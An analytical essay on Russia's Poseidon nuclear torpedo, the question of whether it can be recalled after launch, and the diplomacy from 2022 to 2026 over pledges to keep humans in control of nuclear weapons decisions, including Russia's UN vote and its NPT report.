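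Using Poseidon against ships would change what people control. In July 2018 the Defence Ministry claimed that Poseidon could attack aircraft carrier groups. Unlike a city, a carrier may have moved hundreds of kilometres by the time the weapon arrives. Either someone would have to send the vehicle new positions, or it would have to find and identify the ships with its own sensors. In the second case, a machine would pick the target within limits set by people. Both methods are difficult without risking detection, and analysts doubt that Poseidon can attack moving ships this way.

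The other version, which some reports call Skif, would sit in a container on the seabed until a signal activated it. No crew would be present at the launch to question the order. Hruby found reports of it rare and only partly corroborated, but thought it could seriously affect strategic stability if Russia is building it.

### The days between launch and arrival

Poseidon would take 54 hours to travel 10,000 kilometres at the 185 km/h given on the slide, 77 hours at Sutton's more plausible 130 km/h, and 100 hours at 100 km/h. If it slowed to 50 km/h to make less noise, it would take more than eight days. Hruby estimates that it would need at least 40 hours to reach an American coast from safe waters. Forty hours is about 80 times as long as a ballistic missile takes.

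Suppose a submarine received a launch order by mistake at noon on a Monday and fired a Poseidon at a target 10,000 km away. At 100 km/h, the torpedo would arrive at 4 p.m. on Friday, although everyone in the chain of command might know about the mistake by Tuesday morning.

If the Russian government could not recall the weapon, it could still tell the target country what was coming, where it was going and when it would arrive. Four days is long enough to empty a port and move many people inland, which is impossible in half an hour. But the Russian leaders would have to admit what they had done, and the target country's government would have to believe them and wait for the explosion without striking back.

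Sinking Poseidon would be hard even with Russian help, because the features that protect it from an enemy would also protect it from a government that regretted launching it. Lemmer gives its likely speed as 70 knots, compared with about 25 for an American Virginia-class submarine and 50 for a conventional torpedo. Sutton considers it almost untouchable with current weapons.

If a war ended while a Poseidon was still travelling, the torpedo might destroy a port days after the ceasefire. The victims could not easily tell whether it had been launched before the ceasefire or was a new attack. Russian negotiators could prevent that confusion by disclosing every Poseidon at sea, but after heavy damage to the command system they might not know about all of them.

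The long journey helps human control in one way. Poseidon would arrive days too late to affect a missile exchange, so nobody would rush to launch it in response to incoming missiles. If the carrier submarine was at sea and undetected, Russian leaders could wait until they were sure what had happened. The pressure to launch would come mainly from fear that the submarine was about to be sunk or that no one would be left to send the order.

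### Recall, abort and arming

Lemmer lists "Can Poseidon be recalled after launch?" among the open questions about the weapon. No Russian official seems to have answered it in public. It is also unclear whether the vehicle could abort its mission without returning, or when its warhead becomes ready to explode.

The tests give limited evidence about whether Poseidon can be stopped after launch. Putin said that the reactor ran for a certain period, so a timer or a command stopped it, or it failed. However, a test vehicle needs a way to stop, and engineers could leave that out of the combat version.

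The important design choice is what the vehicle does when no message arrives. There are three possibilities:

| Design | If living leaders change their minds | If the leaders are dead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No contact after launch | It explodes anyway | It explodes |
| Continues unless it receives an order to stop | It stops, if the signal gets through | It explodes |
| Continues only if it receives a confirming order | It stops when nobody confirms | It does not explode |

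The last design would give people the most control, but Russia would have little reason to build it because it would defeat the purpose of a weapon meant to retaliate after an enemy has destroyed the government. Poseidon's designers were probably choosing between a torpedo that could not be contacted after launch and one that could be ordered to stop. A Poseidon that continued unless someone stopped it would work much like the automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet planners rejected.

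To receive an order to stop, the vehicle would have to come near the surface at intervals or trail an antenna. Commanders would also want to know whether the order had worked, but the vehicle could confirm this only by transmitting, which would reveal its position. If it did not reply, the Russian government might tell an enemy that it had called the weapon off without knowing whether this was true or being able to prove it.

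An enemy could also steal or imitate a stop code. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company website, says ballistic missiles were deliberately built with no way to recall or disable them in flight, because of concern about electronic sabotage. Missile designers would rather risk an irrevocable mistake than give an enemy a way to cancel retaliation. Poseidon's designers might well reason the same way, and they would have a stronger case, because an enemy would have days to use the code.

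Poseidon may be no worse than a missile when it comes to recall, since nobody can stop either one after launch if the pessimistic reading is right. But a government barely has time to establish that a launch was a mistake in the half hour a missile takes to arrive, whereas it would certainly know during Poseidon's four-day journey. A way to stop the weapon would therefore be much more valuable on Poseidon than on a missile. Recall is possible with some nuclear weapons, since a bomber's crew can turn back until they release the bomb.

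Successfully aborting a Poseidon in mid-ocean would probably leave its reactor and nuclear warhead on the seabed unless a ship could recover them. If the torpedo had already reached a foreign coast with its warhead unarmed, the coastal state would be left with a damaged reactor in its waters.

### Whether Russia needs it

In 2018 Putin justified Poseidon as a response to American missile defences, which he argued would in time make Russia's nuclear forces worthless. He traced the problem to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty that had limited such defences. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) gives the same justification for both of the nuclear-powered weapons whose tests Russia announced in 2025. Poseidon would avoid these defences by travelling underwater, because they are designed to detect objects in the sky.

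The fear of a decapitating strike makes the argument somewhat stronger. Lemmer imagines that the United States has destroyed most of Russia's missiles, intercepted the rest, disabled its satellites and killed its leaders. In this scenario, Poseidons launched earlier could still be on their way to American cities. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such fear makes automation attractive, because countries that doubt their arsenals would survive are likely to accept more risk from autonomous systems.

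James Mattis, the American defence secretary, said in 2018 that Poseidon did not change the strategic balance because Russia could already destroy American cities. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia's Exotic Nuclear Weapons* (2020), many Western experts dismissed the new Russian weapons on the same grounds. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military whom Lemmer quotes, wrote that improving the existing missiles would have been "infinitely cheaper".

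Poseidon can reach only coasts, so it cannot threaten the American missile fields inland. It would also arrive after the main exchange, too late to reduce the damage to Russia. Lemmer concludes that it would be useful only for revenge.

Both sides could be right if they are thinking about different decades. American defences cannot stop a large Russian attack today, but Putin's argument is about defences that might exist later. Weapons also take a long time to build. Russia started the Khabarovsk in 2014 and has not yet put it into service. Poseidon therefore makes more sense as a hedge against possible future defences than as a response to a present weakness. But a hedge should be cheaper than the alternatives, and Poseidon is expensive because it needs special submarines.

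Analysts have proposed other motives for the programme. It may be a way to develop small reactors for other underwater vehicles. The Insider mentions accusations that officials have used it to siphon off state funds. Putin also clearly values the publicity. The October 2025 announcement came days after the annual nuclear exercises and news of a nuclear-powered cruise missile test, and The War Zone connected it with President Trump's harder line on Russia.

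Joshua Portzer, an American naval officer, argues that Poseidon could be used for a first strike. A surprise explosion at Norfolk or San Diego could cripple the American navy, and the torpedo's slowness would not matter if it went undetected. That depends on the torpedo being quiet, which Hruby doubts. For such an attack, Russia would have to launch days before the war began, and it might easily change its mind in that time. A recall signal would therefore be more useful for a first strike than for retaliation.

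### Poseidon and New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, did not cover Poseidon, a torpedo that could cross an ocean. The only delivery vehicles the treaty limited were land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Each country could deploy 700 of these and 1,550 warheads. In 2018, PISM thought Russia might use Poseidon as a bargaining chip in talks about extending the treaty or limiting American missile defence.

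Russia and the United States extended New START in 2021, and it expired in early February 2026. Its expiry matters far more to the number of Russian warheads than the exemption for Poseidon did. Russian state media reported a plan for 32 Poseidons, which with one warhead each would have added about 2 per cent to the 1,550 deployed warheads the treaty allowed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading hundreds of stored warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers.

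That possibility also weakens the case for building Poseidon. If American defences improved, Russia could put more warheads on its missiles, and it could load its bombers within hours or days. Russia could not do this while it kept to New START, which may have made a weapon outside the treaty's limits more attractive when Putin announced Poseidon.

If New START's limits had covered Poseidon, the United States would have learned how many of the torpedoes Russia had and where it kept them. It would not have learned whether anyone could stop one after launch, because the treaty counted weapons and launchers and did not regulate command procedures. A future agreement could address control after launch directly, for example by requiring each side to disclose any long-range underwater weapon still travelling when a ceasefire takes effect.

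## The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France

New START does not cover command procedures, so the nearest thing to an international commitment on human control of nuclear weapons is one sentence in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote this three-page working paper, dated 29 July, for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened in New York three days later. At these conferences, held about every five years, the parties assess the treaty and try to agree on a final document.

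Russia was not part of the pledge. How much that matters depends on what the pledge commits the three states to, and on whether Russia had a real chance to join.

### What the sentence commits them to

The three governments wrote that they "will maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Employment" is the military word for use.

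"Informing" covers the steps before a decision, such as detecting a launch, judging whether an alarm is real and drawing up options. "Executing" covers the steps after it, when officers send the order and crews carry it out. The sentence doesn't mention who makes the decision, presumably because the three governments took it for granted that a person would. Paul Dean of the US State Department addressed this in May 2024, saying that the decision "would only be made by a human being", Fox News reported.

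The word "critical" narrows the promise. The paper does not list the critical actions, so each government can decide that a step its software performs is not one of them. Nor does the paper define "control and involvement". Control suggests the power to change the outcome, while a person might be involved merely by watching a screen. The "and" means that a government would need both at every critical step, but the pledge sets no minimum for the person's time, information or authority to refuse. Podvig's officer who turns a key when a red light comes on might well satisfy the pledge.

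The three governments also described the commitment as "consistent with long-standing policy" and promised only to "maintain" it. In their own view, then, the pledge required no changes, including to any automation they already used in 2022.

The sentence leaves at least three practices open:

- Predelegation seems to be allowed. An officer who received launch authority in advance is still a human being, so the arrangements that American and British commanders had during the Cold War would probably have passed. "Sovereign decisions" might mean decisions by the head of government, but it could also just mean national ones.
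- Software may recommend responses to an attack, as long as people stay in control of the critical steps. The sentence doesn't limit how far leaders may rely on the recommendation.
- Automated warning is the hardest case. "Informing" clearly reaches it, but a computer that passes an alarm to the general staff without anyone's consent, as the Soviet one did in 1983, might or might not be performing a critical action. A government could argue that the critical action is the assessment by the officers who receive the alarm.

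Neither the sentence nor the rest of the paper mentions artificial intelligence, although officials now usually cite the pledge as a promise about AI. The pledge is therefore broader than they suggest and would apply to a seismic sensor wired to a relay as much as to a neural network.

Two neighbouring items in the paper make the promise somewhat stronger. The governments commit to giving leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", and to keeping weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. A president with four minutes to decide has only formal control, so the commitment on time may matter as much as the one on human control. It is also harder to keep, because a government cannot control how long an enemy's missiles take to arrive.

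The pledge is political, and nobody can verify it. A working paper expresses the views of the states that submit it and creates no inspections or penalties. The three governments offered their list as material that the conference "could endorse", but the 2022 conference ended without an agreed outcome.

Verification would be difficult even if all five powers wanted it. In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Mallory Stewart, then the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, explained that a commitment not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles was a good place to start because other countries can see the missile climb and the debris it leaves in space. A change to the settings of a command system has no comparable visible signs. An inspector who confirmed that an officer in a bunker had to press a button could not be sure that this would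 still be true the next day.

### Why only three governments made it

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, known as the P5) issued a joint statement, best known for the line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". China wrote in a white paper of November 2025, excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), that it had promoted the statement. The five also submitted a joint working paper on reducing strategic risks to the same review conference, according to a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. It is number 33 on the list and the three-power paper is number 70, so it was probably submitted first.

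Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. By July the three Western governments were presenting their own paper as a way of carrying out the January statement. In the paper's opening paragraph, they also condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and called on Russia to recommit to the statement "in words and deeds".

Russia could not have endorsed that language. The sentence on human control is the seventh of nine items in a list further down, and there was no separate text with only that sentence for Russia to sign.

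China had reasons to stay out that were unrelated to human control. The paper also calls for a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons and for governments to publish their modernisation plans and nuclear budgets. In its white paper, China holds that transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions, and that no risk-reduction measure can apply to every country. The war does not explain China's absence, since the paper does not criticise China.

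There is no known public record that the three governments asked Russia to join them in 2022, showed it a draft or suggested it make the same promise separately. Nor is there any record that Russia refused that year. The opening paragraph suggests they did not expect Russia to sign.

### What the United States and China said next

The State Department's 2023 draft of a political declaration on responsible military use of AI included almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons. The published version omits it, as Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). By April 2024, 54 countries had endorsed the declaration, according to Stewart.

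The first easily found public request to Russia came on 2 May 2024, when Dean told an online briefing that the United States would "welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", as The Japan Times (2024) reported. He added that such a statement would be very welcome "in a P5 context", according to the longer version in The Edge Malaysia.

Russia then chaired the P5 process, the regular meetings at which the five powers discuss nuclear policy. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) reprints the official notices. Under Russia's chairmanship, diplomats met in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July, less than three months after Dean's request. China took over as chair and held a meeting on nuclear doctrines in Dubai that December. Britain has been chair since September 2025.

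None of these notices mentions human control, but that is weak evidence that the diplomats didn't discuss it, because Russia's notice about Geneva gives little more than the date, place and participants. According to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the five powers' consultations have become less frequent, lower-level and less substantive.

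The pledge's wording also spread through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about 60 of roughly 100 states backed a non-binding "Blueprint" that repeated the wording on nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China did not back it, and the organisers had left Russia out because of the war in Ukraine. The Blueprint was a general document on military AI with one passage on nuclear weapons, though the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) makes China's decision sound like a defence of machine control.

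Two months later China endorsed the principle. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 16 November 2024 and, according to the American account, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision but not the steps that inform and execute it. A government could automate its whole warning system and launch sequence and still comply. "Affirmed the need" is also weaker than the pledge's "will maintain".

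Congress took up the subject at about the same time. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, which makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the existing principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". A statute is harder to abandon than a working paper because a later president cannot repeal it alone. But this one states a policy and does not forbid any particular system. Its clause about human action covers carrying out the president's decision, but not the information that led to it.

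### Whether the three still hold to it

The United States reaffirmed the commitment in May 2026, in its national report to that year's NPT review conference. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" in every case, both to inform the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons and to carry them out.

The new wording is broader than the old because it drops the word "critical" and covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons as well as the decision to start. But it may be weaker because it replaces "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", and a person can be in the loop without having control.

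American practice is already testing the part of the pledge that covers informing nuclear decisions. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission, where they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. This is compatible with the pledge if people check the results. Kimball doubts that a person in the loop is enough, partly because people under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. He adds that the major nuclear powers have never held sustained talks on how each applies the principle. He wants software that assists early warning to be physically disconnected from launch authority, and he wants governments to report regularly to an international group of experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command. Other governments could then ask about specific tools,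 though the reports would not prove compliance.

There is less evidence about Britain and France, but neither seems to have withdrawn from the pledge. The main policy texts they have issued since then do not repeat it, at least in the passages reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review states that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026 that the decision to use French nuclear weapons "rests solely with the President of the Republic".

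Those sentences are similar to paragraph 20 of Russia's 2024 doctrine, which reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the Russian president. The table compares what each text covers.

| Text | Who made it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working paper, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Critical steps in informing and executing the decision |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states | The same |
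| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision itself |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | Human action in carrying out the president's decision, where AI is in use |
| Doctrine, paragraph 20, November 2024 | Russia | Who decides |
| Policy texts, 2025 and 2026 | Britain, France | Who decides |
| National report, May 2026 | United States | Informing and executing decisions to start or stop nuclear use |

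Up to 2025, Russia, like the other powers, had publicly committed to having humans decide on nuclear use. Neither Russia nor China had made a comparable commitment about the systems that inform that decision and carry it out.

The summits on military AI continued without much support from the largest powers. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, the United States and China declined to back the final declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Digital Pakistan reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present supported its 20 principles, which stressed human responsibility for AI weapons. Kimball writes that the process lacks support from Russia as well as from the United States and China.

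### How Russia accounted for its silence

No Russian official seems to have answered Dean's request directly in public. An explanation has to be pieced together from remarks on related subjects.

In September 2023 the United States sent Russia a diplomatic note suggesting ways to replace New START. By Stewart's account, Russia rejected it three months later, citing American support for Ukraine. Under that policy, Russia would not have welcomed a new commitment made at Washington's request, whatever its content. But Russia kept attending the P5 expert meetings, so it had not stopped discussing nuclear risks altogether.

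The closest thing to a reply came in June 2024, about a month after Dean spoke. At a conference in Moscow, someone asked Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister in charge of arms control, whether Russia could guarantee its nuclear security in an era of competition over AI. He answered that recent groundwork in nuclear deterrence "will allow us to ensure our own security for decades to come", according to Reuters. He did not say whether people or machines would control Russia's deterrent.

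Russia's fullest statement is a 2025 paper on military AI, sent to the UN secretary-general, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239* (a submission under General Assembly resolution 79/239). Russia calls it premature to negotiate rules of conduct or principles of "responsible" use, and argues that the Western idea of responsible use rests on disputed criteria that international law does not recognise. It describes the REAIM summits as destructive and not inclusive, and objects to talks that leave out major developers of AI weapons, including Russia. It prefers an existing group of government experts in Geneva that works by consensus, so Russia can block any result it dislikes.

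In the same paper, Russia says that a human being always remains responsible for decisions to use force, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. The paper does not mention nuclear weapons.

This is a good explanation of why Russia would not endorse the Seoul Blueprint, even if it had been invited. It works less well for the 2022 pledge. The three governments made that pledge at an NPT conference, where Russia is a full member, so the complaint about exclusive forums does not apply. Russia could also declare outside any forum that its president and officers control its nuclear weapons.

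No Russian analyst has published a well-known account of why Moscow stayed silent before 2026. Russia may have thought that paragraph 20 already answered the question, wanted to deny the United States a diplomatic success during the war, or seen some value in leaving foreigners unsure about Perimeter.

### What can be inferred from Russia's absence

Several times since 2022, states have stayed out of a text without opposing what is in it, though staying out can also be a sign of opposition. China did not join the 2022 pledge and declined the Seoul Blueprint, but two months later it endorsed human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed the sentence on nuclear weapons from its own declaration in 2023, but in May 2024 its officials still described the commitment to human control as clear and strong. In 2026 it declined the A Coruña declaration and, within months,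 reaffirmed that a human would stay in the loop.

A government's silence about human control is weak evidence that it plans to let machines launch its nuclear weapons if it would probably stay silent anyway. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of such a plan at 10 per cent, and that a government with one would stay silent 90 per cent of the time. If a government without such a plan would stay silent 80 per cent of the time, because of a war, a grudge or a dislike of Western initiatives, then silence raises the analyst's estimate only to about 11 per cent. If a government without such a plan would stay silent only 30 per cent of the time, silence raises the estimate to 25 per cent.

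The strength of the argument therefore depends on how likely Russia was to stay silent for other reasons. In July 2022 that was almost certain, because the text on offer condemned Russia. It was less certain after May 2024, when Dean asked for a similar statement, which would not have required Russia to sign a condemnation of itself. Russia could have made the statement in one sentence, without accepting inspections, at a meeting it was chairing. Its two years of silence after an open request are better evidence than its absence from the 2022 paper. They are still not strong evidence, because the request came from a government with which Russia was refusing to negotiate on arms control.

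Nobody can verify the pledge, so a government with something to hide could make it and carry on as before. Such a government might even have more reason to make it, if it wanted to reassure its enemies. Outsiders can therefore infer little about what the equipment under Kosvinsky Kamen can do from the fact that Russia did not sign in 2022, and they could have inferred about as little if it had.

The absence of a similar Russian pledge did matter in practice. When a government has made a public promise, others can ask how a new bunker or a general's article is consistent with it. Up to 2025 they could ask this of the United States, Britain and France, but with Russia they could cite only paragraph 20, which Russia could satisfy as long as the president had given permission at some stage.

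In the spring of 2026, Russia made what was apparently its first statement on human involvement in nuclear decisions, a sentence in its national report to the NPT review conference, according to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026).

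## Russia's vote, report and objection at the UN, 2025 to 2026

A few months before that sentence appeared, Russia had voted against a UN General Assembly resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems. At the review conference itself, it reportedly objected to a passage on the same subject in the draft final document. Within about seven months, Russia thus affirmed the principle in its own words but twice resisted wording proposed by others.

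### What Mexico's resolution asked for

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 and submitted its draft in October. The UN General Assembly's library record of the draft lists its first co-sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan (an ally of Russia), Kiribati and Malta. The draft went to the First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, and then to the full Assembly, which adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the dangers of AI in nuclear command.

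Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and Mexico assured the committee that the text created no new process and cost nothing. The demands stand in four numbered paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025):

1. The Assembly "demands" that, for as long as nuclear weapons exist, humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
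2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies on AI in these systems. The policies should affirm that humans will control the systems, which "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should also tell relevant forums, voluntarily and without harm to national security, how they put this into practice.
3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures on the subject, including at meetings of treaty parties.
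4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session.

The first paragraph goes further than the 2022 pledge, because it drops the limit to "critical" actions and covers the whole command system. It also applies whether or not a system uses AI, so it would cover Perimeter. The second paragraph is more specific about what a machine may not do, but it applies only to systems that include AI. A simple circuit that launched command missiles when sensor readings and a loss of communications met its conditions would fall only under the first paragraph.

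The Assembly did not define control or oversight, so Russia could still argue that a president who had switched on an automatic mode the day before had exercised both. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, complained that the text ignored what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons, according to the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the 2024 statement by China and the United States and of the long-standing policy of France and Britain. It quoted the 2022 wording but credited only France and Britain with it, although the United States had co-written the pledge. Four of the five recognised nuclear powers therefore appear once each, and Russia does not appear. The Assembly then urged "other similar explicit declarations", which only Russia among the five had yet to make.

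### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, names the three nuclear-armed states that abstained.

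| State | Vote on 1 December 2025 | Did the Assembly note an affirmation of human control? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Against | Yes, with China |
| Britain | Against | Yes |
| France | Against | Yes |
| Russia | Against | No |
| China | Abstained | Yes, with the United States |
| India | Abstained | No |
| Pakistan | Abstained | No |
| Israel | Against | No |
| North Korea | Against | No |

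Strategic Simplicity writes that the resolution passed despite opposition from Russia "and the other nuclear weapon states". That is wrong about China, which abstained, but no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Russia had asked other delegations to join it in voting no, with little success. Belarus, which hosts Russian nuclear weapons, was not among the nine states that voted no.

The vote is a poor guide to what governments think about human control, because the United States, Britain and France had all promised to keep such control and still voted no. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), those three and Russia requested votes on the text. The Assembly voted separately on two paragraphs. A preamble paragraph on AI's technical limits, such as malfunctions and misleading outputs, passed by 104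 votes to 7 with 47 abstentions. A paragraph putting the subject on the next year's agenda passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The Assembly did not vote separately on the demand for human control, so no state had to vote against that demand by itself.

States that did not vote for the nuclear resolution also gave reasons unrelated to whether a person should decide on nuclear use. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. The American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it feared "centralized control over a critical technology", and the Arms Control Association considers the US vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that view.

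Egypt voted in favour, but its delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" after all Mexico's efforts to find common ground.

### Russia's explanation of its vote

Russia explained its position on 30 October 2025, before the committee voted. The source is an automatic English transcript, the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), which is a more reliable record of Russia's argument than of its exact words.

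The delegate called it counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability, and said the discussion should take place mainly among states that have nuclear weapons because it touches "extremely sensitive issues". Russia also considered the initiative "clearly premature" because governments had not agreed on what artificial intelligence means, or on "the related concept of human control". Until they did, it argued, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

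The complaint about definitions has some merit, since the 2022 pledge does not define its main terms either. But vagueness is a reason to improve a text, and Russia offered no definition in this speech. A few months later, its own report used equally undefined terms.

Russia's argument about the proper forum is weaker. It told the Assembly that nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves. They already had a place to do so in the P5 process, which Russia chaired for part of 2024 and which is the only regular meeting of nuclear powers it attends. But Strategic Simplicity interprets Russia's 2026 national report as a clear refusal to pursue measures to reduce nuclear risks through that group.

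In the same speech, the delegate opposed a plan for a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The plan was unrelated to AI, and the Assembly approved it by 170 votes to 2. Russia again objected to doing the work "in isolation", this time from negotiations on specific agreements, and warned that the group's material would have no authority for Russia. Its objections to the AI resolution therefore seem to be at least partly its usual response to disarmament proposals from states without nuclear weapons, so they are weaker evidence that Russia is worried about Perimeter in particular.

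The delegate did not claim that Russia keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons, although that would have been an easy way to soften the vote. The delegate also did not defend a right to automate.

### The sentence in the national report

Russia submitted its national report before the NPT review conference opened on 27 April 2026. Such reports date from the 2010 conference, which asked all parties to describe how they were carrying out the treaty. Much of Russia's report repeats existing policy documents.

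Russia first restates that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. It then declares that, "on an ongoing basis", it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including "strict control at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership". It calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress.

| | 2022 pledge | Russia's 2026 report |
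| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | The three "will maintain" it | Russia "ensures" it, as "an absolute constant" |
| What people do | "Control and involvement" | "Decisive" involvement and "judgment" |
| Which steps | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
| Who decides | Not stated | The president |
| Role of the leadership | Not stated | "Strict control" |
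| Technology | Not mentioned | "Technological progress" |

Some of Russia's words are stronger than those in the pledge. "Judgment" suggests that a person weighs the situation, whereas someone can be involved without doing so. "On an ongoing basis" suggests that people are present throughout.

The pledge is more precise about where people must be involved, while "the field of nuclear weapons" could include anything from a satellite alarm to guarding a warehouse. "Decisive" may narrow the claim further, because if people need only be involved at the decisive moment, Russia can choose which moment that is. "Control" refers only to the leadership's ordinary political control, which any government claims over its weapons.

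The phrase "strict control" in the sentence on human involvement may reflect a dispute over custody of Russia's weapons in Belarus as much as any concern about machines. Elsewhere in the report, Russia states that control over those weapons is permanently centralised and "is not transferred to anyone". This answers critics who suspect a breach of the NPT's ban on transferring nuclear weapons to other states.

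The passage on human involvement does not mention artificial intelligence, early warning, predelegation, the preliminary command or Perimeter. It also does not cover a dead or unreachable leadership, the case for which the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

Suppose the leaders issue the preliminary command and die, and officers in a reserve command post then decide to launch. People are involved and use judgment, but the highest leadership's only control is the permission it gave earlier. Russia could still reasonably claim that its sentence covers this case.

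If the leaders switched the system to an automatic mode before they died, a person would have made the decisive choice, but before the attack. Nobody would judge whether the explosions on Russian soil meant war or an accident. On an ordinary reading, human judgment "on an ongoing basis" rules this out. A Russian lawyer could still argue that switching the mode on was the decisive involvement. Russia has not said which reading it intends.

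The report carries more authority than General Khalin's articles about automatic retaliation because it is an official document that Russia submitted to a treaty conference. The report and the articles do not conflict, since Khalin described what the equipment can do and the report describes how Russia runs its forces, but outsiders cannot check either account.

Russia had in effect done part of what the Assembly urged by making its own explicit declaration, but it had not published a policy on AI in nuclear command or explained how it keeps people involved. It seems unlikely to explain more. In the same report, Russia argues that more transparency is not a "fail-safe way to reduce strategic risks" and that an ill-considered policy could increase them.

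### The review conference of April and May 2026

Strategic Simplicity treated the sentence as encouraging. The Non-Aligned Movement, Brazil and a group of pro-disarmament states called the New Agenda Coalition had all asked in their papers for language on human control, so agreement on this subject seemed possible at the conference.

The NPT review conference ran from 27 April to 22 May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026). Andrey Belousov, an ambassador who shares his name with the defence minister, led Russia's delegation. Belousov (2026), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told the general debate on 29 April that Russia would always judge disarmament initiatives in light of "political-military and strategic realities". He added that Russia's only legal benchmark on disarmament was the treaty itself. The NPT contains no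 rules on how a nuclear power commands its weapons, so on that view Russia has no obligations to the other parties on human control.

On 5 May Belousov told the committee on nuclear disarmament that the nuclear powers first had to remove the root causes of their conflicts, and that otherwise "none of the models for reducing nuclear danger can be viable". He referred delegates to two Russian working papers for wording that Russia wanted in the final document. He did not mention AI or human control in either speech, or repeat the sentence from the national report.

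Russia reportedly objected to draft language on human control as unnecessary, and the conference dropped it. This seems inconsistent with Russia's position in October, when it called a commitment premature because nobody had defined human control. A principle that still needs a definition is unlikely to be too obvious to mention. Perhaps Russia meant that it had already addressed human control in its own report and saw no reason to repeat it in a shared text.

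Observers disagree about who was responsible. One reported that Russia alone objected, while another blamed the nuclear-armed states together.

The argument for blaming Russia alone is that the other four recognised nuclear powers had each already endorsed human control in some form, so they had less to lose. The objection also fits Russia's known position.

On the other hand, three of those four powers had voted against Mexico's resolution months earlier, and China had not supported it. A government may accept a principle in its own paper but not want it in a document that other states can use to question that government. Because the final document needs consensus, one open objection is enough to remove a passage, and any other government that privately wanted it removed could stay quiet.

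The two accounts are compatible if Russia was the only state to object openly and others did little to save the passage. Judging by the states' earlier statements, Russia probably bears most of the responsibility. But given the Western powers' vote in December, it is hard to assume that they would have defended the language.

The deletion had little practical effect, because the conference ended without consensus on a final document.

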